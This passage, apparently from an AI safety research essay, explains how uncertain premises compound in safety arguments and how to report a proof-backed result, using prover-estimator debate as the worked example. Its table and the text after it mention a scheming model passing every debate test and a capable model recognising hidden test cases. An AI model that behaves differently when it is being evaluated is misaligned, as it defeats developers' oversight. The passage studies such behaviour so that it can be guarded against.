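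If the two unproved premises are not independent, the total could be anywhere from 80% to 90%. It is 90% if they always fail together and 80% if they never do. A shared cause of failure helps here because the argument fails if even one premise is false. It hurts in the example of the ten papers because each paper was supposed to back up the others. An assessment has to state whether each result is a necessary premise or a backup before anyone can tell whether a connection between results helps or hurts.

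Assigning a probability of 1 to each proved premise is also generous. If each of the eight had an independent 3% chance of being weaker than its source, which is the rate in the Formal Conjectures audit, and the assessment needed the original version, the total would fall to about 63%. Rereading the eight statements would then help more than any further work on their proofs.

The remaining 19% is the probability that the argument fails. The model might still be safe for some other reason, but this argument gives the developer no evidence of that. The risk accumulates if each agent helps to assess the next. If five successive assessments each had an independent 81% chance of resting on true premises, the chance that all five did would be about 35%.

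### Reporting a checked result

Resolution expects "our theories and proofs will be toy". Its founders conclude that another experiment could always add to the confidence they get from a proof, but they also write that a proof is worth a thousand experiments for choosing promising directions for automated research. These views are compatible because a proof can show that an idea works in a simplified model, while experiments can test whether that model resembles real training.

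Anyone who reports a checked result can make this division visible by including four things:

1. The theorem, in its exact formal version and in plain words.
2. Every assumption needed to apply it to the real system, including assumptions about software that the theorem never mentions.
3. The evidence for each assumption, with a note of whether somebody proved, measured or only judged it, and whether other assumptions rely on the same evidence.
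4. An experiment that could show each assumption to be false, with its result or a statement that nobody has run it.

For prover-estimator debate, the theorem would be the one about debaters whose payoffs are within a tolerance of the best they could get. A report on a model trained with this kind of debate might contain the following entries.

| Assumption | Evidence | Experiment that could show it false |
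|---|---|---|
| Training brings both debaters within the tolerance | No theorem covers neural networks, and simple gradient steps can move away from an equilibrium | Keep training Bob against a fixed Alice and see whether his payoff rises by more than the tolerance |
| Alice can break nearly every question into subclaims that tolerate a few wrong answers | Depends on the subject, and mathematical proofs and programs often lack this tolerance | On questions with known answers, change the few subclaims that matter most and see how often the conclusion changes |
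| People judge the final subclaims correctly | Judges in early experiments had trouble with arguments that hid their flaws | Give judges subclaims that specialists have already settled |
| The model behaves in use as it does in debates | A scheming model could also pass every test in a debate | Hide test cases in ordinary work and compare the model's answers |

If training raises Bob's payoff sharply, the first assumption is false. If it doesn't, Bob may be close to his best reply, or the training method may be too weak to improve him, so the report should state how the developers trained him and for how long. Hidden test cases can also be inconclusive, because a capable model may recognise them. The developers could strengthen this test by asking a separate team to disguise the cases and reporting how often the model could tell them from real work.

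Some assumptions about software are easier to test. A developer can run the deployed model and the version in the proof on the same inputs and look for differences. A tool like Hypothesis, which tests the running program directly, could search automatically for inputs that produce them. A single difference larger than the proof allows shows that the theorem doesn't apply to the deployed model, but finding none doesn't establish that the two versions always agree.

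The report also needs a date and the exact version of the model. When the developer trains the model further, the theorem remains true, but the evidence about the debaters' payoffs and the model's behaviour in use came from experiments on the old weights. The developer has to run those experiments again before citing the theorem for the new version.
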